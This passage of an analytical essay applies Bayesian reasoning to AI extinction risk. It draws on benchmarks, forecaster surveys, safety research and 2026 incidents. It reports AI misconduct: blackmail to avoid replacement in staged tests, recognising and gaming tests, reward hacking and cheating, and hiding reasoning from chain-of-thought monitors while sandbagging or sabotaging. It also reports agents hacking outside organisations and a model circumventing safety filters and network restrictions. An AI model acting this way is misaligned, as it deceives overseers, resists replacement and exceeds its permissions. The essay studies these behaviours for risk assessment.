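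A forecaster who accepts the 2% and the 10% needs only a probability of rapid progress to get an overall estimate. If she puts it at 25%, which is an assumption, and treats every other future as slow, her risk of a mass-death catastrophe by 2100 is

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

If she becomes certain that progress will be rapid, her estimate rises from 4% to 10%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. News about the speed of progress can't raise her estimate above 10% unless it also makes her think extinction is more likely in the rapid case.

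Real news leaves much uncertainty about whether progress is rapid. If an AI system breaks a benchmark record that had a 90% chance of falling this year under rapid progress and a 60% chance under slow progress, her probability of rapid progress rises from 25% to 33%, and her risk estimate rises from 4% to 4.7%. The record is 1.5 times as likely to fall under rapid progress as under slow progress, but only about 1.17 times as likely to fall if the catastrophe will happen as if it won't. Any signal that bears on the risk only through an intermediate fact is weakened in this way. The table shows the same calculation for other signals, with illustrative probabilities in the second and third columns.

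| Signal | Chance if rapid | Chance if slow | Risk by 2100 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected record | 90% | 60% | 4.7% | 1.17 |
| That record fails to fall | 10% | 40% | 2.6% | 0.64 |
| Surprising result | 30% | 10% | 6.0% | 1.53 |
| Very surprising result | 20% | 2% | 8.2% | 2.13 |
| Signs of a slowdown | 20% | 40% | 3.1% | 0.78 |

The size of the update also depends on how likely someone already thought rapid progress was. People who have long expected an explosion of AI capabilities should change their risk estimates the least when one seems to begin. For example, someone who is already 80% sure of rapid progress has a risk estimate of 8.4%, and becoming certain would raise it only to 10%, a ratio of 1.2.

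The 2% and the 10% are medians, but these calculations treat them as one person's beliefs. For example, one expert might give 1% for both the slow and rapid worlds, a second might give 10% for both, and a third might give 2% for the slow world and 40% for the rapid one. The medians would be 2% and 10%, even though the first two experts think speed makes no difference and the third thinks it multiplies the risk by twenty. Anyone using the method should use their own two conditional forecasts.

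The forecasts also don't measure how much speed itself adds to the risk. An expert might consider catastrophe more likely in the rapid world partly because she thinks progress will be rapid only if governments leave the companies alone. Slowing AI down by means other than government intervention would then not lower the risk all the way from 10% to 2%. This matters a lot to a politician who wants to present the difference as the benefit of a slowdown, but it doesn't matter for updating on news, because Bayes' rule uses only the conditional probabilities.

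The survey also had a moderate scenario, which the example folds into the slow one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts what share of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. On average, they forecast 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The paper first reported these figures as the chances of each scenario, which would seem to support the 25%, but the institute later corrected the wording. Someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid" and equally certain that those panelists will be wrong. Readers therefore still have to supply their own probability of rapid progress.

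### Which results were surprising?

Surprise is best judged against what people predicted beforehand, and on several measures the experts expected too little progress. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The jump looked like five years of expected progress, but it rested on only a few problems. One reader pointed out that the test had 15 problems, of which the new model solved five. Older models had already solved three between them, so the new one added two to the number that some AI could solve.

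METR's time horizons are a broader measure. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for software tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. When the panel answered in April and May 2026, the record was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR then published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

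Part of the surprise came from a cautious forecast. METR's chart had shown the length of tasks doubling about every four months, and extending that trend from 1.5 hours in April gives more than six hours by the end of December. But the trend reaches three hours only in late August, so the May result was also well ahead of it.

The panel's forecast was further off for FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In the panel's first surveys, in 2025, the median expert predicted a score of 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath's three easier tiers. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the fourth and hardest tier, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported.

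The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that are all solvable by humans, rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The model that scored 62.7% scored 99.9% on the same day when it could use memory-management software designed by OpenAI. People who design a new benchmark choose problems that current models fail, so steep rises from near zero, like this one, are common among benchmarks that models later master. Such a rise reflects the choice of problems more than a rise of the same size on an old test would.

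Forecasters who expected faster progress were surprised too. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that AI agents for programming had improved faster over the previous three to five months than its forecasters had expected. The same group wrote the AI 2027 scenario, which had superhuman AI arriving within a few years. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher says he made only a small update when two models beat his expectations around the end of 2025, since some releases are bound to be larger jumps than others. He made a larger update when the next models beat his raised expectations as well. If progress were slow, a second surprise after the forecaster had already adjusted would be harder to explain than a single one.

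The Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, shows a roughly normal year of progress, which is evidence against an acceleration. The index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so a spectacular result on one of them affects it less. According to Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, the best public model scored 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The earlier trend was 14 to 15 points a year.

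Time horizons may overstate or understate AI progress, depending on the range of task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about two minutes and half an hour, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By this account, time horizons overstated early progress, and the more recent gains were harder to achieve.

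In his November 2026 post *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks. He compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. In that work, AI succeeds at far shorter tasks than extending METR's line would suggest. The gap widened from June to October 2026, as OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than either that line or the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Naam has almost no comparable data from Anthropic because the company has not released it.

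METR has tried to close this gap. In November 2026, it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which reports results on tasks that are longer and more open-ended than the old ones. Progress on the checkable tasks is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

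Even the impressive results fit a future of slow progress better than they may seem to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four classes of scenario for 2030, developed by the OECD, and describes all of them as plausible. In the slowest, progress stalls some time after 2025 because of diminishing returns, a shortage of chips or a fall in investment. AI systems in 2030 can then quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they still make things up and need a lot of supervision. Most of the record results of 2026 are compatible with this scenario, because they rule out slow progress up to now but not a stall before 2030.

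### Measures of automated research

AI companies use their models to develop the next ones, and if this speeds up the work enough, progress could feed on itself. Whether it will is more relevant to rapid progress than any mathematics score. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration before 2029. The study measured progress by effective compute, which is how much more computing power the old methods would have needed to match a new model. A threefold acceleration would mean that effective compute grew as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

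The median expert put this at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. Both groups said they would learn little if AI beat human experts on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, since many of them expected that by 2027 anyway. If AI did better than people at open-ended projects that take a human researcher a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 if one treats the medians as a single person's answers. The experts' median would rise only from 20% to 20.5%.

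By this standard, the most useful result in METR's November update is that the models failed to design a usable test. That task comes closest to the open-ended work that the superforecasters said would change their minds.

Evidence from inside Anthropic points the other way. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain this. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about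 80% of the acceleration, mostly by helping human researchers, who still run the work.

The estimate is fragile. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes models from other laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR raised about its own result. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

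Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details could show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but a reader still has to trust METR for much of the result, so her likelihood ratio for the published report should be lower than METR's ratio for the data.

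In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This is the most dramatic number, but it deserves the least weight. METR called it very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier research in which people misjudged how much AI helped them.

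Whether the doubling was news to someone depends on what they had read. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 in September and then one of 1.7. Readers who believed those estimates learned only that the figure had risen from 1.7 to 1.9, mainly because METR could include unreleased models. Zvi had expected something like this and updated slightly. He thinks people who updated a lot were right to do so, but that their earlier views were mistaken.

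Naam and METR do not flatly contradict each other, because one looks at how long a task AI can finish in everyday work at OpenAI and Google, and the other at how fast benchmark scores rise at Anthropic. AI could speed up a whole company by helping researchers a great deal with short tasks, even if it could not take over a project. If so, the acceleration is real but may depend on people for longer than the time horizons suggest.

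### Should accurate forecasters of progress be trusted on risk?

If worried experts foresaw AI's progress and relaxed forecasters did not, the worried experts may also be right about extinction. The 2022 tournament lets us test part of this, because 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

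| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group did well, but the experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. This overstates the evidence, because the outcomes were plainly not independent: the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Counting them as a single typical result gives a ratio of about 2.8.

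Suppose a reader gives equal weight to the two groups' median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, so her own estimate is 1.7%. If she accepts or rejects each group's views as a whole, a likelihood ratio of 2.8 in favour of the experts raises her estimate to 2.3%, and a ratio of 65 raises it to just under 3%. The corresponding likelihood ratios for extinction itself are 1.4 and 1.8. Even the ratio of 65 is weak evidence for extinction, because it can't raise her estimate above the experts' 3%.

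She has reasons to doubt that the views come as packages. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. This is a rather blunt test, because many of the questions concerned topics such as energy and nuclear weapons, and a person can forecast those well and AI poorly. Still, the result counts against any simple claim that better forecasters worry more, or that they worry less.

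The experts may have done better on AI simply because specialists expect fast progress in their own field, which in AI happened to be correct. On the climate questions, the specialists expected too much progress. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual price of $7.50. They were also further off than the superforecasters on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. The experts' better forecasts on AI don't show that they can tell a dangerous technology from a safe one.

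Two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. A forecaster of AI progress can extend the trend in benchmark scores. There is no series of past cases for the danger after advanced AI arrives, so someone skilled at forecasting progress has little data to use in forecasting that danger.

In METR's pilot study, experts and superforecasters estimated the probability of extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probabilities were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they supposed that AI progress sped up threefold or even tenfold, but this did not close the gap. Some superforecasters doubted that even very capable AI would soon overcome physical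 obstacles and human intervention. They could have had good reasons for this doubt even if they were completely wrong about the speed of AI progress.

A record of underestimating AI progress is therefore a reason for a forecaster to raise his probability of rapid progress, but not his estimates of the risk with or without it. Suppose a forecaster accepts the panel's estimates that the risk of a mass-death catastrophe by 2100 is 2% without rapid progress and 10% with it. If he gives rapid progress a 10% chance, his overall risk is 2.8%. If his bad forecasts persuade him that 40% would have been more sensible, the risk rises to 5.2%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.9.

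### A range for the ratio

Suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster gave rapid progress a 25% chance, and that she accepts the panel's two figures. She has to judge how many times as probable the next year's capability evidence, taken together, was in a world of rapid progress as in one of slow progress. The expert forecasts that missed in the same direction and the acceleration at Anthropic make a ratio below 1 hard to defend. The near-normal year on Epoch's index, the poor results on open-ended work and Naam's data make a ratio above 4 look too high. Both limits are illustrative judgments.

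They give a likelihood ratio for a mass-death catastrophe by 2100 of between 1 and 1.7. If the evidence was twice as probable under rapid progress as otherwise, the ratio is 1.3 and her estimate rises from 4% to 5.2%. For someone already 80% sure of rapid progress, the same evidence would give a ratio of at most about 1.15.

The newspaper reader's 5% is her probability of extinction, which the panel did not forecast. If the same range applies to extinction, a year of AI progress should leave her estimate between 5% and 8.2%.

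## What safety research and incidents say about the risk

Safety research matters more to an estimate for 2100 than news about capabilities does, because it is about how dangerous powerful AI will be, while capabilities news is mostly about when it will arrive. But researchers can experiment only on the models they have.

A safety result can show that a problem exists, that a method fixes it in today's models, or that the fix will still work in much stronger ones. In 2025, for example, several leading models would blackmail people in staged scenarios to avoid being replaced. Anthropic added some training material aimed at this behaviour, which fell to essentially zero in tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, according to *Alignment is not solved* (2026) by Jan Leike, who leads the company's alignment science team.

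A company will want to fix a model that blackmails people whether or not AI eventually kills everyone. The discovery and the fix were therefore both fairly probable either way, so they are weak evidence about extinction. Proof that such fixes keep working once models are more capable than the people checking them would be much stronger evidence, but nobody has it. Leike says alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce.

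### What a passed test is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model passes a certain safety test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes it 60% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, and a failure multiplies them by 0.40/0.05, or 8.

If the dangerous model can often detect that it is being tested, and behaves well enough to pass 90% of the time, the ratio for a pass becomes 0.95, so a pass is almost no evidence either way. The ratio for a failure drops to 2, because the dangerous model now fails so rarely that a failure could plausibly be a safe model's occasional slip.

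These ratios are about whether one model is dangerous. That is only indirect evidence about whether AI will cause extinction, so the evidence for extinction is weaker still. The table uses an assumed 30% chance that the model is dangerous if AI is going to cause extinction by 2100, and an assumed 20% chance if it is not.

| Result | Ratio for "this model is dangerous" | Ratio for extinction | A 5% estimate becomes |
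|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, model can't recognise the test | 0.63 | 0.96 | 4.8% |
| Failure, model can't recognise the test | 8 | 1.29 | 6.4% |
| Pass, dangerous model often recognises the test | 0.95 | 0.995 | 5.0% |
| Failure, dangerous model often recognises the test | 2 | 1.08 | 5.4% |

Running more tests helps less if some dangerous models recognise them. Suppose half of dangerous models recognise tests and pass 90% of the time, while the other half don't and pass 60% of the time. Ten passes in a row then give a likelihood ratio of about 0.3 for danger. Someone who assumed that no model recognises tests would have calculated 0.01, about thirty times smaller. After the ten passes, 98% of the remaining probability of danger comes from models that recognise tests, and an eleventh test of the same sort would probably not detect them.

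### Do models recognise tests?

Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this model, released in February 2026, can often distinguish a test from real use even without mentioning it. But the arithmetic above depends mainly on how much recognizing a test improves a model's behavior.

Researchers can estimate how much a model's recognition of tests distorts safety results by suppressing the internal activity that represents "this is a test" and observing its behaviour. Doing this to Opus 4.6 modestly increased certain kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic judged the model about as well aligned as its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that test recognition was not distorting the results much yet. He expects later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less.

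The results for Opus 4.5 were similar. Leike reports that his colleagues traced much of the model's awareness of tests to one set of training data and removed that data. The finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. If it had been behaving well only because it knew it was being tested, its behaviour would probably have worsened. Other training continued in the meantime, so the effect of removing the data can't be isolated, and Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models.

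These measurements suggest that in early 2026 a pass was worth closer to 0.63 than to 0.95. But suppressing a model's representation of a test works only if researchers have found all of it, and they might have missed part of it in a model that hid its intentions well. A critic on LessWrong argues in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* that the company's verdict of "very low" risk for that later model is more confident than the evidence justifies, because the model may recognise the tests and the judges are other AI models. The critic does not claim that the model is unsafe.

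### What people had predicted

A safety result should move an estimate only if optimists and pessimists expected it to different degrees. Optimists here think the methods that work now will carry over to much stronger models, and pessimists think the methods will fail.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that do alignment research by themselves. The agents run on Claude Opus 4.8 and try to fix ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents work on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent reads the literature, proposes a training method, tries it for about half an hour on a single processor, checks the score and starts again. It never sees the test questions, and a method that damages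 the model's general abilities is disqualified.

For all ten faults, the best method also worked on a test the agents had not known about, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to write a proposal, on all seven faults the humans worked on. Chen, Wen and Kirchner concede that the comparison was unfair, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each of the agents' results is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

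Optimists had been predicting something like this for years. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) discusses OpenAI's plan, when Leike worked there, to build a trustworthy AI that could research alignment as well as a human and have it solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. Earlier in 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had already reported that agents outperformed people on another alignment problem, so the August result was not very surprising. Pessimists had not denied that this could happen either. Few of them doubt that AI can improve a score, but they think nobody can devise one for the hard part of alignment. The superforecasters in the conditional trees study expected to learn almost nothing about extinction even if OpenAI announced that it had solved the whole problem.

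Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment in which the company asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap between that version's alignment score and a perfect one. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training process, had closed 72%. A weaker model can therefore correct a stronger one, at least when people can measure the fault and nothing suggests that the stronger model is resisting. Anthropic did not test whether such improvements survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

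The agents tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. Anthropic adds that future models might not do so.

A month later OpenAI reported that kind of change. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and companies monitor it for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

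The same overview says Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when the monitors have also got worse at detecting misbehaviour. To illustrate, if they caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, the flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. The real drop in detection is probably much smaller, since OpenAI found the evasion mostly when it had asked the model to evade monitoring.

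Pessimists had given this result a higher probability. In a discussion in late 2025, one alignment researcher expected chains of thought to become illegible or disappear in the long run, while the more optimistic Adrià Garriga-Alonso expected that sabotage by a model would show up either in its chain of thought or in measurements of its internal activity. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote on X that he was "deeply worried" by the trend because the company has no good substitute for monitoring chains of thought, The Stack reported. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Astra's design, a looped Transformer, may not hide much of its reasoning, but that several safety experts fear other companies will take the idea further until nobody can follow how a model thinks.

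Anthropic's risk ratings have changed less than its models have. Its report on Opus 4.6 called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". The summary for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally rated alignment risk "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected this on 25 June to "very low", the rating in the body of the document. Claude Sonnet 5 was also rated "very low", although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model puts the risk above that of earlier Sonnet models. Opus 5 followed in July with the same rating, and Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* notes that Anthropic considers the risk higher than for anything it released before Mythos Preview.

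So the risk has risen but stayed within the same broad category. It rose even though Opus 5 is Anthropic's most aligned model to date on the company's automated audit, according to its *System Card* (2026). Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives the likely explanation, that alignment is improving but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If a new model misbehaves half as often but could do three times as much harm, the risk goes up by half. Anthropic's admission is believable because the company has little to gain from making it, but optimists and pessimists would both have predicted a rising rating as its models became more capable.

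Models can also pick up misbehaviour in training. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the test that checks a program. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, reports in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that models which learned to reward hack in the company's real training environments went on to misbehave badly in other ways. He had warned in early 2024 that training might accidentally favour harmful "personas", and gave this a 10–15% chance of being catastrophic. But the models' misbehaviour was easy to spot, and researchers found ways to reduce it. One is to tell the model during training that the cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as a villain.

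The table gives illustrative numbers for these results. They depend on the assumption that today's methods have an 80% chance of failing in much stronger models if extinction will happen by 2100, and a 30% chance if it won't.

| Result | Chance if methods carry over | Chance if they fail | Ratio for failure | Ratio for extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents repair ten measurable faults | 85% | 75% | 0.88 | 0.94 |
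| Blackmail falls to about zero in tests | 60% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Reward hacking spreads into wider misbehaviour that is easy to spot | 40% | 40% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Written reasoning becomes harder to monitor | 50% | 75% | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| Anthropic's stated risk rises slightly | 80% | 85% | 1.06 | 1.03 |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives 1.02, assuming the results are independent. Someone who reads only about the repairs, or only about the monitoring, will get a different impression.

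### Two readings from one company

Leike and Hubinger both work at Anthropic and know the same results. Both think current models are fairly well aligned and say that the hard problem, overseeing systems smarter than people, is still ahead. Yet Leike calls himself more optimistic than he has ever been, while Hubinger remains very worried.

Leike first wrote about his optimism in 2022, but he grew nervous in early 2025 when he saw that models with a lot of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) lied and cheated more. He described this in an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well". Over the next six months, Anthropic scaled up this training further, and its models behaved much better. Because he had written his fears down, he couldn't tell himself later that he had expected the improvement.

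He also thinks people need only a model that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research, rather than having to align a superintelligence themselves. He expects them to be able to check the model's work because it is in their own field. He admits that progress on tasks without a clear measure of success has been poor, despite much effort in 2025. A harder objection, from a reader of his post, is that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake.

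Hubinger likes the plan too, but he worries about sabotage. A misaligned model too weak to take over the world could still pass on its aims if people use it to design its successor, and a more capable model could then take over. A model might be able to spoil an experiment just by flipping a sign, which it could do without writing down any suspicious reasoning.

Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty by his colleague Chris Olah, on which making AI safe might be about as hard as building a steam engine, landing on the Moon, or solving one of the deepest open problems in mathematics. The faults researchers have fixed so far are at the steam-engine level. Hubinger thinks fixing them does little to rule out that alignment is as hard as landing on the Moon, because researchers would have seen much the same results so far if it were. He thinks the evidence since 2024 has a likelihood ratio near 1.

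He has still updated where he saw reason to. In 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that simply training ever larger models to predict text would produce a catastrophically misaligned one. After two years of scaling without any sign of this, he lowered that to 1–5%. Taking the midpoints, that is an odds ratio of about 0.38, well outside the range of weak evidence. He had also put the danger from harmful personas at 10–15%, and the danger that training on long real-world projects, such as running a business, would reward models for seeking money and power at 20–25%. If the three dangers are independent and these two estimates are held fixed, his total probability of a catastrophic alignment problem falls only from 37% to 34%, an odds ratio of 0.88. He gives no figure for extinction.

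Garriga-Alonso thinks Hubinger is not critical enough of pessimism. In a reply to the post, he points out that people who made the older case for doom predicted that AI would pass the human range of intelligence in minutes and pursue its goals ruthlessly. Instead, AI has improved gradually and behaves rather like the people whose writing it learned from. He also expects each model to be only a little smarter than the one before, so that the earlier model can check the newer one. Hubinger replied that the gaps between models are growing. Another researcher disputed this, citing Epoch's index as one measure on which progress over time looks like a straight line.

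Both can be right about the evidence, because each applies to a different kind of pessimist. Suppose the chance of seeing mild-mannered models in 2025 was 20% if AI is ruthless from early on, 80% if trouble comes only when models outgrow their overseers, and also 80% if there is no extinction. Someone who put the probability of extinction at 5%, entirely because of early ruthlessness, should have dropped to 1.3%. If she had split the 5% evenly between early ruthlessness and late trouble, she should have dropped to 3.2%. If she had put it all on late trouble, she should have stayed at 5%.

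In 2019, Hubinger and his co-authors wrote about trouble that appears late, so the idea is less suspicious than it would be if pessimists had made it up after early trouble failed to appear.

The same arithmetic may explain why some people have changed their minds so much. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of AI-caused human extinction in January 2026 from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The midpoints imply a likelihood ratio of about 1/12. No single safety result from the period justifies so large an update, but it would make sense for someone who had replaced one picture of AI with another. Dalrymple found current models more aligned than he had expected, and he hopes weaker models can be used to oversee stronger ones.

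Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that basic oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard the world tries to reduce it. If so, good results could do some harm by persuading people to stop trying. Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job in December because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work.

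### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported.

These are facts about what models do when they get the chance, and argument alone could not have supplied them. But the agents were doing hacking exercises, so breaking into systems was close to what people had asked them to do. METR, which investigated the July attack, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

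Ordinary work provides similar evidence. While Anthropic's staff used Opus 5, monitoring caught it trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. A rate near that limit would still mean hundreds of cases a day for a product that gives millions of answers daily. However, most takeover scenarios require a system with long-term plans for power, and an overzealous assistant is some way from that. Hubinger still worries that training on long projects will turn such an assistant into a system with those plans.

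The incidents were also fairly predictable. If the newspaper reader had given a serious AI break-in a 60% chance in 2026, seeing one could raise her 5% estimate to at most 8.3%, and it would rise that far only if extinction required such a break-in.

Scott Alexander's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) takes this idea much further. He imagines someone who, before COVID, was torn between two theories, one giving a 33% chance per decade of a pandemic caused by a laboratory leak and the other a 10% chance, for an average of about 21%. Proof that COVID came from a laboratory should raise that person's estimate for the next decade to 27.5%, and proof that it didn't should lower it to 20%. Someone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably also want to ban it at 20%, so it matters surprisingly little where COVID came from. In his view, people should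 estimate in advance how often terrible events happen, prepare accordingly, and not change their minds when those events occur at about the expected rate.

He acknowledges exceptions. An event can show that the forecaster's model was wrong, or be so improbable on her view that a single case is enough to refute it. And some events, like a spouse cheating at the first opportunity, tell us more about what a person is like than about how often something happens.

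AI incidents resemble several of Alexander's examples, but his best ones are mass shootings and terrorist attacks, which have happened so often that one more barely changes the average. There was no comparable record of AI systems breaking into companies. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that the chance of such a break-in in a given year is 50% or 1%. A single case should raise her forecast for the next year from about 25% to 49%. This follows Alexander's reasoning, but the update is much larger because she was much less sure of the frequency. Her estimate of the probability of extinction should change far less, since break-ins are only loosely connected to it.

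A second incident should count for more if it happens at a different company than if it happens at the same one. Alexander says he would start to update if an unlikely event happened twice in a row. But if Anthropic searched its records because of the news about OpenAI, the two disclosures are not fully independent.

Near misses are also weak evidence that defences are good. Suppose AI break-ins happen in 60% of years if models are reckless and 10% if they aren't, and that people contain a break-in before anyone dies 99% of the time if defences are good and 90% if they are poor. One break-in without deaths is then 6 times as likely if models are reckless as if they aren't, but almost as likely with poor defences as with good ones (a ratio of 0.91). Near misses are therefore mainly evidence of how often things go wrong, and it would take a long series of them to show that the defences are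 good.

A new model that causes no disaster is only weak evidence that later models will be safe. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander compares this to a patient who takes 100 mg of an experimental drug against his doctor's advice, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, mocking the doctor's warnings until he dies from taking 1,000 mg. If one theory gives each step a 2% chance of disaster and another gives it none, three safe steps lower a 50% belief in the dangerous theory only to 48.5%. Someone who predicts disaster with 90% confidence each time should lose credibility fast. A few people have talked about AI that way, but most warnings were about a small chance of disaster at each step.

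Alexander thinks dramatic events mainly help people coordinate, because everyone who already wanted to act sees at once that others will join in. This is a reason to lower an estimate of the probability of extinction after an alarming incident. OpenAI released Astra with stricter isolation inside the company, monitoring of everything the model does there, and an alignment check that it must pass before staff can use it. Companies and governments might do more after a worse scare.

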